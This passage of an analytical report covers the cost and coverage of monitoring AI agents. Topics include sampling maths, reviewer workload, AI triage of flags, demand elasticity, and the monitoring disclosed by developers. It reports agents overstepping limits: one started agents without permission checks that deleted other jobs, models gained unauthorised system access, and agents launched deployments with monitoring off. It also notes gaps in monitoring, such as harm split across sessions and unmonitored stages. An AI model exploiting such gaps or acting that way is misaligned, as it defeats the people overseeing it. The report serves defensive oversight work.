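Suppose a monitor reads a random share q of an operator's sessions, and in each session it reads, it detects a certain harmful behavior with probability d. Its chance of catching any one occurrence is qd. If the behavior occurs in n separate sessions, the chance of catching it at least once is

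1 − (1 − qd)^n

With 1 percent coverage and 80 percent detection, qd is 0.008. If the behavior occurs 500 times, the monitor has a 98 percent chance of catching it at least once. If it occurs only once, the chance is 0.8 percent.

If sampling has a 0.8% chance of catching each occurrence of a harm, the first catch comes, on average, at the 125th occurrence (1 divided by 0.008). Sampling therefore suits harms that an operator can tolerate a hundred or so times before fixing the cause, such as a new model's habit of faking test results. After one catch, the developer can search its stored records for more cases. Sampling does not suit the theft of a customer database because, as Pramod and colleagues point out, nobody can recall leaked data.

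The formula assumes that detections are independent, which is often too optimistic. A monitor with an 80 percent detection rate might always catch four kinds of behavior out of five and never catch the fifth. The chance of catching a randomly chosen kind that occurs 500 times is then 79 percent, and more occurrences would hardly raise it. The formula also assumes that the occurrences fall in different sessions. If all 500 happen in one long session, the monitor has a 1 percent chance of reading any of them.

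Harm that an agent spreads over several sessions is even harder to catch by sampling. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and others in which an agent split a covert task across several code changes. Only a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it, while monitors that were simply given more history missed it. A monitor that reads one session in a hundred can't keep such a record.

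A cheap monitor that reads every run is often better than a good monitor that reads only a sample. Reading a finished 50-step run once costs about 7 percent of what the agent cost to run, so a monitoring budget of 1 percent covers about one run in seven. If the monitor detects 80 percent of the one-off harmful acts in the runs it reads, it catches about 11 percent of all such acts. A probe-based cascade that reads every run for the same 1 percent would do better if it detected more than 11 percent of them. Running the better monitor on a small random sample is still worth the money, because it can reveal harms that the cheap one always misses.

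### How many reviewers the flags require

People have to review some of what the monitors flag. Suppose an operator has 10 million sessions a day, its monitor flags 0.05 percent of them, and a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag. Reviewing the 5,000 flags would take about 417 hours, which is a full day's work for about 52 people.

| Share of sessions flagged | Flags a day, 10 million sessions | Reviewers | Flags a day, 100 million sessions | Reviewers |
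|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 52 | 50,000 | 521 |
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 396 | 380,000 | 3,958 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 10,417 | 10,000,000 | 104,167 |

These are the numbers on duty each day. Covering weekends with people who work five days a week takes 40 percent more.

The two lower rates are only illustrative, because they come from Anthropic's weapons classifiers, which block requests automatically instead of queuing them for people to review. But monitors of agents can have similar rates. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts on its most-used internal platform.

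As inference gets cheaper, human review becomes a larger share of monitoring costs. If each session costs as much as the ten-step run priced earlier, the agents cost $5.4 million a day, and a cascade that adds 1 percent to that costs $54,000. At $50 an hour, reviewing 5,000 flags costs about $20,800, or 28 percent of monitoring costs. If inference becomes five times cheaper and nothing else changes, the cascade costs $10,800 and human review's share rises to 66 percent.

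If use also grows tenfold, the operator needs ten times as many reviewers. To manage with the original 52, it would have to cut the flag rate to 0.005 percent, or one session in 20,000, without missing more of the harm.

Pramod and colleagues' benchmark allows 10 percent false positives, so its results are weak evidence of how a monitor would perform at such volumes. To reach a 0.05 percent rate, a monitor would have to flag 200 times fewer harmless sessions, and it might then miss many of the attacks it caught at 10 percent. The benchmark is also too small to measure such a low rate, because a monitor with that rate would flag, on average, fewer than one of its 947 harmless transcripts for prompt injection. The results are more useful for comparing designs or choosing the first stage of a cascade.

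Some operators keep alerts very rare. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents checked tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from the company's own deliberate tests. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to read carefully. According to OpenAI, the monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, although employees can report only what they notice.

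### What happens when reviewers fall behind

At some software companies, AI already produces work faster than people can check it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many.

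| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Nearly all of the additional pull requests therefore got a lighter check.

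The company did not undo a larger share of its changes afterwards, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. This is some evidence that AI can take over routine review. But they caution that their measures miss many defects, and nobody would undo a deliberately hidden backdoor, because nobody would know about it.

Reviewers may also check less carefully when they expect to find nothing. In an experiment from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked drafts of client briefs, 30 percent of which had errors. When told the true rate, reviewers looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. When told the rate was 3 percent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Reviewers who looked up the relevant line always corrected the error, so the failures came from not checking.

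People who review AI flags can reasonably expect any given flag to be a false alarm. If one session in 100,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 80 percent of those, only 80 of the 5,000 daily flags are real. A reviewer who checks 96 flags in a day sees one or two real cases. Reviewers may also get worse as the number of flags grows, as Anthropic's paid testers did.

Operators can measure how well reviewers judge flags by planting known cases among them. American airport security does this by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Pistillo and colleagues recommend similar tests for AI companies and say that nobody has published one for the people who review AI monitors' flags. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that planted errors may also keep reviewers engaged, and recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. The tests could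 overstate reviewers' usual performance, since people may be more careful when they suspect a test.

### Can AI triage the flags?

Another AI model could read the flagged transcripts and dismiss the false alarms. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, reading a 50-step transcript once costs about 20 cents, so reading 5,000 a day costs $1,000. If the model dismisses 90 percent of them, five reviewers can handle the rest, and the total daily cost falls from $20,800 to about $3,100. Using GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs four times as much, would raise the total to only $6,100.

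Anthropic relies heavily on such filtering. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 internal transcripts a week, and that people read about 50 after automated filtering and AI summaries. At five minutes each, reading all 100,000 would take 208 full-time reviewers, while reading 50 takes about four hours. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review.

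The triage model reviews only the sessions that the first monitor flags, so it can remove flags but can't recover harmful sessions the first monitor missed. If the first monitor catches 80 percent of harmful sessions and the triage model wrongly dismisses a tenth of those, detection falls to 72 percent. Triage also won't remove many false alarms if both models flag the same harmless behavior.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that such a panel is worth:

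k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect that on less than one item in the whole test.

Buying the triage model from a different company might not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found judges from different providers about as correlated as those from the same one. Using better models may not help either, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grow more similar as capability increases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as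 Rubric Judges* (2026) tested cheaper judges of a different type and found that they were mostly wrong on the same cases as language models, so combining the two in a cascade gained little. None of these studies tested monitors on attacks by or through agents, where the overlap could be larger or smaller.

A monitor that uses a different kind of evidence looks more promising. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, which reads activations, with two classifiers that read text. The probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and cost less. An operator that rents a closed model can't read its activations, but could compare an agent's transcript with independent records, such as server logs.

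AI summaries can also influence the people who read them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favor. Reviewers therefore need access to the original transcript as well as the summary.

Operators can check the triage model by having people read a random sample of the flags it dismissed. *Counting the Bandages* recommends seeing about 3/q clean cases in a row before skipping review, where q is now the highest error rate the operator would accept. If the true rate were q, a run that long would occur only about 5 percent of the time. To show that fewer than 1 percent of dismissed flags were real, reviewers would have to read 300 of them and find no real ones, which would take 25 hours. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take 250 hours.

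### The cost of waiting for approval

The delays from approving actions in advance add up over a long run. If each check takes three seconds, checking every action in a 50-step run adds two and a half minutes. If a person has to approve three of the steps and spends five minutes on each, the run takes 15 minutes longer, even if a reviewer is always available immediately.

Usually nobody is free at once. In a simple queueing model, where flags arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the average wait is

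s × u / (1 − u)

where s is the average time a flag takes and u is the share of time that the reviewer is busy. With five-minute flags, one reviewer who is busy 80 percent of the time keeps each flag waiting for 20 minutes on average. At 95 percent, the wait is 95 minutes. Larger teams have shorter waits, but they also need some slack, so 52 reviewers would be too few for 5,000 flags if agents had to wait for the answers.

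Companies have a strong incentive to avoid these waits. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude sessions already spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. Removing all the waiting would let such a session finish up to five times as fast.

Checking an agent's actions afterwards avoids delaying them but leaves the agent free to act in the meantime. In an OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, the monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. An agent taking one step every ten seconds could take about 1,000 steps over that whole period. Faster or cheaper monitoring would have shortened only the first 15 minutes. Letting the monitor or the reviewer pause a run immediately might have saved much more time,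 though it would sometimes interrupt harmless work.

### Where to place monitors among several agents

Many systems divide a task among several agents. For example, one agent might plan the work, another search the web and a third write code. The operator then has to decide which agents' output to monitor.

In *AgentSoV*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapt a method that factory engineers use to decide which stages of a production line need sensors. They treat each agent's output as a sensor reading and estimate how an error at one stage affects later ones. They then choose the stages that together best distinguish the possible sources of error, avoiding those that would only repeat information. For example, reading a wrong final answer alone may not reveal whether the search or the code was at fault, but reading the search agent's output as well could.

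Monitoring 10 percent of the stages located faults as well as monitoring all of them on Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. The same method needed much broader coverage on BFCL, a set of tasks in which an agent uses tools one after another. In a third system, ignoring two of the agents improved the results, so more monitoring isn't always better.

These tests measured how well the method found the step that caused an ordinary failure, not how well it caught deliberate misuse. Even with everything monitored, the method identified the exact step only about 39 percent of the time on Magentic-One. An attacker could also learn which stages the operator doesn't monitor and act there. An operator that uses this approach for security should therefore vary some of the stages it monitors.

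*How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a few strong, expensive models correct the errors of many cheap agents. Each additional corrector helps less than the last because their effects overlap. In that situation, an operator can add correctors one at a time, each where it removes the most error per dollar. The paper proves that a version of this procedure achieves at least 63 percent of the error reduction of the best possible plan with the same budget. The procedure favors agents whose output influences many others, so the planning agent will often be a good place to start.

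### Dividing the budget by what is at stake

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that reviewers should prioritize outputs by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer can still do anything about them, how much harm they would cause and what the review costs. The most suspicious output is therefore not always the one most worth reviewing. The benefit was modest in the paper's own test. When reviewers could read 20 percent of outputs, this ranking nearly tied with ranking by risk alone on one measure and did better on another.

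Multiplying the factors gives a rough estimate of the harm that a check prevents per dollar:

p × L × d × r / c

p is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the loss it would cause, d is the chance the check detects it, r is the share of the loss the operator can still prevent at that point, and c is the cost of the check, including any delay. The following figures are invented.

| Action and check | p | L | d | r | c | Harm prevented per dollar |
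|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edit with a backup, AI check the next day | 1 in 1,000 | $20 | 80% | 90% | $0.01 | $1.44 |
| Payment to a stranger, AI check the next day | 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | 80% | 10% | $0.01 | $4 |
| Payment to a stranger, AI check beforehand | 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | 80% | 100% | $0.02 | $20 |
| Turning off a monitor, human approval beforehand | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | 90% | 100% | $5.00 | $18 |

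Checking a payment before it goes out costs twice as much as checking it the next day but prevents ten times as much harm, because the operator can rarely get the money back. Requiring human approval to turn off a monitor is good value, even though it costs hundreds of times more than an AI check. Requiring human approval for every file edit, at the same price per approval, would prevent less than half a cent of harm per dollar spent.

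For the worst harms, p and L are guesses, and different guesses can change the result a thousandfold. Operators may therefore prefer a fixed rule for actions they can't reverse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending high-impact, irreversible or unfamiliar ones to people. For an AI developer, the actions sent to people might include deploying a new model or weakening the oversight of its agents. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents have already launched deployments with monitoring turned off. They also say that companies have not made clear which decisions they will always reserve for people.

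Within each group, some cases are more worth checking than others. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method that learns where AI predictions are least reliable and sends more human checks there. It was as accurate as spreading checks evenly, but needed up to 22.7 percent fewer checks in one case and 4.5 percent fewer in another. If the larger saving carried over to monitoring, it would reduce a team of 52 reviewers to about 40, which is useful but far too little to offset tenfold growth.

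An operator also needs a plan for surges in flags. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose reviewers read 50 a week. Clearing the backlog at that pace would take almost two years. At five minutes a flag, the backlog is only 417 hours of work, so ten trained people borrowed from other teams could finish in about a week. Even a week may be too long if the agents are still running, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends pausing low-priority agents when reviewers can't keep up.

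## How much more AI is used when the price falls?

The few published estimates of demand imply that a tenfold fall in the price of inference would multiply AI use by about 6 to 13. These estimates come from studies of individual products, so the immediate effect on the whole market is probably smaller. But AI use has recently grown much faster than falling prices alone can explain.

### Elasticity and the Jevons paradox

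Price elasticity is the percentage rise in use that follows a 1 percent fall in price. If the elasticity ε is the same at every price, a price that falls by a factor of F changes use and spending as follows:

use is multiplied by F^ε

spending is multiplied by F^(ε − 1)

Spending therefore rises only if the elasticity is above one. The table shows the effects of a tenfold price fall. The last column is for an operator that currently reads 20 percent of its AI activity and keeps its monitoring budget fixed in dollars, while the monitor's price also falls tenfold.

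| Elasticity | Use | Spending on AI | Coverage from a fixed monitoring budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 0.32× | 63% |
| 0.78 | 6× | 0.6× | 33% |
| 1 | 10× | 1× | 20% |
| 1.1 | 12.6× | 1.26× | 16% |
| 1.5 | 32× | 3.2× | 6% |

When the elasticity is above one, a fixed monitoring budget also covers a shrinking share of AI activity as the price falls. At 0.78, spending on AI falls by 40 percent and coverage improves, while at 1.1 spending rises by 26 percent and coverage gets worse. In both cases there is far more activity to monitor, and the amount that nobody reads grows about fivefold at 0.78 and 13-fold at 1.1.

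The Jevons paradox is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain's coal consumption had soared after James Watt's steam engine made it possible to do the same work with less coal (Fortune, 2026). In AI, computing corresponds to coal, and tokens correspond to the work. People normally buy more tokens when tokens get cheaper, but the paradox occurs only if they buy so many more that total computing also rises, which requires an elasticity above one. Investors care a great deal about whether the elasticity is above or below one, because that determines whether price cuts raise or lower the industry's revenue.

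### What the demand studies measured

Comparing prices and sales across different models gives a misleading elasticity, because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using open-weight models on OpenRouter, where several companies sell access to the same model at different prices. Each of its 32,539 observations is one company's daily token count for one model. The paper estimates how use varied with price, controlling for the service's speed and the length of text it accepted.

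| What the estimate also allows for | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between dates | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Differences between dates and between models | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Each model's popularity on each day, and lasting differences between its sellers | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The last estimate is the most credible, but its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true value could be above or below one. The estimate also overstates how much the whole market responds to price. If one of ten companies selling a model cuts its price, some of its new business comes from the other nine. OpenRouter's software also sends many requests to cheaper sellers automatically, so part of the measured response involves no decision by a customer. Demirer and colleagues expect a substantially smaller elasticity for the market as a whole, and they read their result as evidence against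 a Jevons paradox in the short run. They call the estimates preliminary, and the estimates do not appear in the abstract of a later version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a New York University study, also covers closed models. Their sellers so rarely change the price of an existing model that there was almost nothing to measure, so Lisk grouped the models into 20 products, such as one company's flagships or its budget models, and tracked each group's average price and use over the 27 weeks to February 2026. The estimated elasticity was 0.78.

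This figure depends on a guess about how much AI use takes place outside OpenRouter, which nobody observes. Lisk assumed that the whole market was twice the size of OpenRouter. If it is 1.5 times the size, the elasticity is 1.10, and if it is 2.5 times, the elasticity is 1.21. At three times, the model fails because it implies that higher prices increase sales. A group's average price can also fall without any seller changing a price, because customers move to a cheaper model within the group. Lisk treats the level of price sensitivity as only suggestive.

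The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither can establish whether the elasticity is above one. Both also filter out overall market growth, which was very large. OpenRouter's weekly tokens tripled during Lisk's 27 weeks.

### The price cut on GPT-5.6 Luna

OpenAI's price cuts in the summer of 2026 come closer to an experiment, because they were large and sudden and left one model out. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes what happened on its marketplace. From July 27 to August 14, OpenRouter customers got 50 percent off GPT-5.6 Luna, the budget model, and GPT-5.6 Terra, the mid-range one. On July 30, OpenAI also cut its list prices by 80 percent for Luna and 20 percent for Terra. The flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at the same price and serves as a rough control.

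| Model | Total discount from July 30 | Daily tokens, compared with July 8 to 26 | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8× | 1.1 |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6× | 1.9 |
| Sol | none | 1.1× | – |

The elasticities are rough because they leave out the three days before the list prices changed. Each is also for a single model, so much of the increase may have been users switching from other models. Luna and Terra's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent. OpenRouter calculates that about three-quarters of this gain came from other companies' models and the rest from OpenAI's other models.

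But a model's share can fall even if its use doesn't. Suppose OpenRouter handled 1,000 tokens, seven of them on Luna and Terra, and the discount added 77 new tokens on those two models. Luna and Terra would then have 84 of 1,077 tokens, or 7.8 percent. The other models' combined share would fall by the same 7.1 points that OpenRouter reports, even though no users had switched.

Token counts are more informative than shares. Use of other companies' models rose slightly during the discount, though use of Anthropic's did not, and use of OpenAI's other models fell slightly. At least some of the new Luna and Terra use was therefore new to OpenRouter. How much was new depends on what would have happened without the discount. OpenRouter's traffic had grown fivefold in the six months to May, a pace that would add about 18 percent between the two periods. If use of other companies' models would otherwise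 have grown at that pace, a lot of it switched to Luna and Terra.

Some of the new use on OpenRouter may also have been existing AI use that moved from elsewhere. The 50 percent discount applied only through OpenRouter, so anyone buying Luna directly from OpenAI could halve their bill by switching.

On August 15, the prices of Luna and Terra on OpenRouter doubled when the 50 percent discount expired, leaving only the list-price cuts. Over the next six days, daily use of the two models averaged 38 percent more than during the discount. Only about a third of the customers who had tried the models kept using them, so the growth came from a minority of large accounts. Six days is a short period, but the rise shows that something other than price was driving demand. Customers may have been moving software they had tested during the discount into regular use.

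### Growth that price does not explain

Over most of 2026, paid token use on OpenRouter grew 44-fold while the average price per token fell by 83 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Spending rose 7.6-fold. With an elasticity of 0.78, the fall in price would explain about a fourfold rise in use, and other causes would have to explain a further 11-fold rise. With an elasticity of 1.1, the fall in price would explain a sevenfold rise, and other causes a further rise of about sixfold.

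Some published "elasticities" attribute all of this growth to price. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026), a venture capitalist's blog post, divides growth in use by the fall in price and gets 4.3 for businesses on the spending platform Ramp and 6.8 for OpenRouter. OpenRouter's own measure fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth, but that could be because fewer new customers were arriving, not because customers had become less sensitive to price.

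In the latest four-week comparison on OpenRouter, tokens rose by 39 percent and spending was flat, which corresponds to an elasticity of about one. *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) describes the elasticity as heading towards zero because spending has stopped growing. This goes too far, because at an elasticity of zero, use would not have risen at all.

The studies by Demirer and Lisk measure how customers respond within days or weeks. Over several years the response should be larger, partly because organisations adapt slowly. The journal version of the Demirer study, quoted in asator's newsletter article *KI ist anders*, gives the example of a hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis. It has to redesign how its staff work, retrain them, get regulatory clearance and settle who is liable for mistakes. A lower token price this week does not change any of these requirements, but it makes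 the hospital more likely to start work on them.

There is plenty of room for this kind of growth. Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that the median American business on Ramp spent $11.95 per employee on AI in July 2026, while the top tenth spent $650. If the median business used AI as heavily as the top tenth does now, its use would grow about 54-fold with no change in price.

Cheaper tokens also make new applications worthwhile, and these tend to arrive in jumps. Suppose having an agent check a contract overnight is worth $1 to a company but costs $3. Halving the price to $1.50 adds no use, but halving it again to 75 cents makes every contract worth checking. IMD, a Swiss business school, points to a precedent in internet bandwidth, where prices collapsed but corporate spending did not, because companies that had used the network for email began streaming video.

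Agents that run unattended could make such jumps larger. A person using a chatbot can read only so many answers in a day, however cheap they are, but an agent can work through the night and start other agents. The main limits on agent use are therefore the budget and the supply of worthwhile tasks.

Better models can also increase demand even when the price stays the same, but the evidence from individual launches is mixed. Demirer and colleagues compared the use of leading models in the 20 days before and after several launches in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but less capable than the best models, seemed to add to total use without reducing the use of other models. Most launches made little visible difference to the overall trend. Better models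 may still account for much of that trend, since companies can take months to build a product around a new capability.

Token counts probably overstate the growth in what needs monitoring. In the ten-step run priced earlier, 162,000 of the 195,000 tokens were text that the agent had already read. As agents replace chatbots, this repetition raises the token total and, because of caching, lowers the average price. YipitData, a market research company, calls caching a major driver of recent changes in the price customers effectively pay. A monitor that reads each step once need not reread all of this text, so its workload grows more slowly than the token count.

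### More tokens or better models?

In 2025, buyers spent the savings from cheaper inference on both more tokens and more capable models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million input tokens throughout the year, even though the price of any given level of ability was falling fast. The median token came from steadily better models, with scores on a combined benchmark index rising from 0.30 in January to 0.44 in December.

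Few buyers used the most capable models. At the end of 2025, even the 90th-percentile token came from a model scoring about 0.6, when the best available scored above 0.7. The ability people paid for also varied with the task. The models they used had an average score of 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation.

The move to better models continued into the spring of 2026. Silicon Data's expenditure index, which is the average price per token weighted by use, doubled after late 2025. Fortune reported this in June as a doubling of spending on language models, but the index doesn't measure total spending. Buyers moving to more expensive models would raise this average. On Vercel's AI Gateway, another marketplace for developers, the average price rose by almost 20 percent in May and was flat in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens*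 (2026).

By late summer, many businesses were economising. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that relatively cheap models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet series, were driving growth in volume, and that some companies had set defaults to steer employees away from frontier models. Among the top 1 percent of businesses, median spending per employee fell from $7,976 in July to $7,205 in August. Ramp cautions that many engineers take August off and that later transactions could change the figures. Even so, the top 1 percent provide about 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses, according to *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026).

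中财网's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on OpenRouter's data, reports that large companies tend to keep the savings from lower prices, while growing companies whose main products depend on AI tend to use more of it. The data leave out free models, subscriptions and customers who use their own accounts with AI companies, so the pattern may not hold across the market.

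Using more tokens increases the amount of text to monitor, and using better models may require a more capable monitor. In 2025, OpenRouter's customers were using both more tokens and better models.

### Is the supply of chips the real limit?

Some industry leaders argue that AI use depends on how many chips are available and has little to do with price. In *There's not enough AI*, Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive on how much demand the company already has for 2028, and Nvidia's on cloud chips being sold out. If every chip is busy, a price cut lengthens the queue but cannot increase total use until someone adds capacity or makes better use of the existing chips.

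Some evidence supports this view. Demirer and colleagues found that sellers processed text more slowly when they had more requests, as expected if they were short of capacity. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's summer price cuts left out its most powerful model. Larger models need more chip time per token, so a company short of chips has good reason to steer customers towards smaller ones.

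But a company with no spare capacity would be unlikely to cut a model's price by 80 percent, and OpenRouter's customers did get nearly 14 times as many Luna tokens. Part of the capacity came from software. OpenAI says improving the low-level code that runs on its chips helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20 percent. That is far too little to account for the increase, so OpenAI must also have had spare chips or taken some from other work.

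Spending patterns in the autumn also count against a general shortage. Phillips reports that AI use surged while growth in spending slowed sharply, with the heaviest users slowing their spending the most. Customers who could not get enough AI would have been bidding for more. These figures again come largely from Ramp, whose records miss many large contracts. Tunguz notes that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through direct deals and cloud marketplaces that don't appear in corporate card records, and that the company's revenue grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. A shortage may well have held back the use of the best models in the spring, even if price mattered more for ordinary ones by the autumn.

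Use could multiply even during a chip shortage. If every chip is busy and better software gets ten times as many tokens from each one, total use rises tenfold with no new chips. That is within the 6- to 12.6-fold increase that the demand estimates imply for a tenfold fall in price. If the number of chips also doubled, use could rise 20-fold.

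## How much AI use goes unmonitored, and would cheaper monitoring change that?

Nobody knows what share of the world's AI use goes unmonitored. Two developers publish coverage figures for their own internal agents, which range from 100 percent down to 0.02 percent depending on the company and the kind of traffic. No comparable figures exist for companies that deploy agents, or for people who run open-weight models on their own machines. Cheaper monitoring would help operators that want to monitor more than they can afford to. But much unmonitored use comes from set-ups that nobody connected to a monitor, customers who don't want their data stored, and users who have no reason to monitor themselves.

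### Who can monitor what

| Who could monitor | What they can see | Disclosed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A developer watching its own internal agents | Transcripts, activations and its own system logs | 99.9% of coding traffic at OpenAI; 0.02% to 100% at Anthropic, by type of traffic |
| A provider watching customers' traffic | Text and activations, but little of what happens on the customer's systems | Anthropic runs real-time classifiers on all traffic to its most capable models; no figure for closer reading |
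| A company watching agents it rents | Transcripts and its own system logs, but no activations from a closed model | No overall figure |
| A user running an open-weight model privately | Everything | None |

A coverage figure also applies only to the harms the monitor is built to detect. A provider that runs a weapons classifier on every request has full coverage for weapons and none for agents that delete the wrong files.

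### Developers' own agents

OpenAI says it uses its most powerful models to monitor 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic. The remainder comes mostly from custom or local set-ups that aren't connected to the monitor. Monitoring the rest would add almost nothing to the bill, so price can't be the reason for the gap.

In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic gave separate rates for different kinds of internal traffic. One monitor reads only what the agent writes at a given step, while a second, more expensive one also reads the preceding conversation.

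| Internal traffic, most users | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with long reasoning, from the most common agent software | Response only | 100% |
| Other responses with long reasoning and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| Tool calls that take actions, from the most common agent software | Response and earlier conversation | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Response and earlier conversation | 0.2% |
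| All traffic | Response and earlier conversation | a further 0.02% |

The second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags.

At the 25 percent rate, the monitor reads more than 25 percent of actions, because it also reads the steps before each call it samples. If Anthropic samples calls independently, an action followed by nine more calls has ten chances of being read, so the probability that the monitor reads it is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94 percent. The last action in a run has only a 25 percent chance. At the 0.2 percent rate, even the first action of a 50-step run has less than a 10 percent chance.

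*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of a later and much longer document from the company, lists the same sampling rates and adds that the second monitor reads roughly half of the tokens from common agent software at some point.

The summary also describes an incident in one of the gaps. An employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic learned of this from the missing jobs and thinks the agent meant to delete only its own, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

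Another gap was that the April rates did not apply to reinforcement learning or most evaluations, although Anthropic kept records of nearly all of them. In July, the company disclosed three incidents in which models under evaluation had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had finished. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

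Other developers disclose less. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, found no company besides Anthropic and OpenAI that had published information about this kind of monitoring. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) has since reported that the company built monitors into its internal agents and is working to improve their coverage. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Google DeepMind with extending its safety framework to internal deployment, but that extension doesn't show how much of the agents' activity is read.

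### Customers who don't want their data stored

A provider can screen each request as it arrives without storing it, but it needs some record of earlier requests to find an attack spread over many of them. An OpenAI policy head gave reporters an example: someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access and what security tools can detect in a later one (Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026)).

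Many business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider processes their text and then discards it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it ended this option for its most capable models and required 30 days of storage. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that the storage also protects customers. It said it had seen attackers use stolen accounts against the accounts' owners, and had caught several of them only by comparing requests over time.

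At four characters per token, the text of a 50-step agent run takes up about 0.4 megabytes, and storing it for a month costs far less than a cent. Firms with strict privacy and regulatory duties objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement, and less than three months after it began, Anthropic relaxed it for some customers. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30 days is still the default, but eligible customers can get zero retention on Fable models for a limited time, for their own internal applications. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, therefore overstates the change. Real-time classifiers still run on all of these customers' traffic. Older Claude models were never subject to the requirement.

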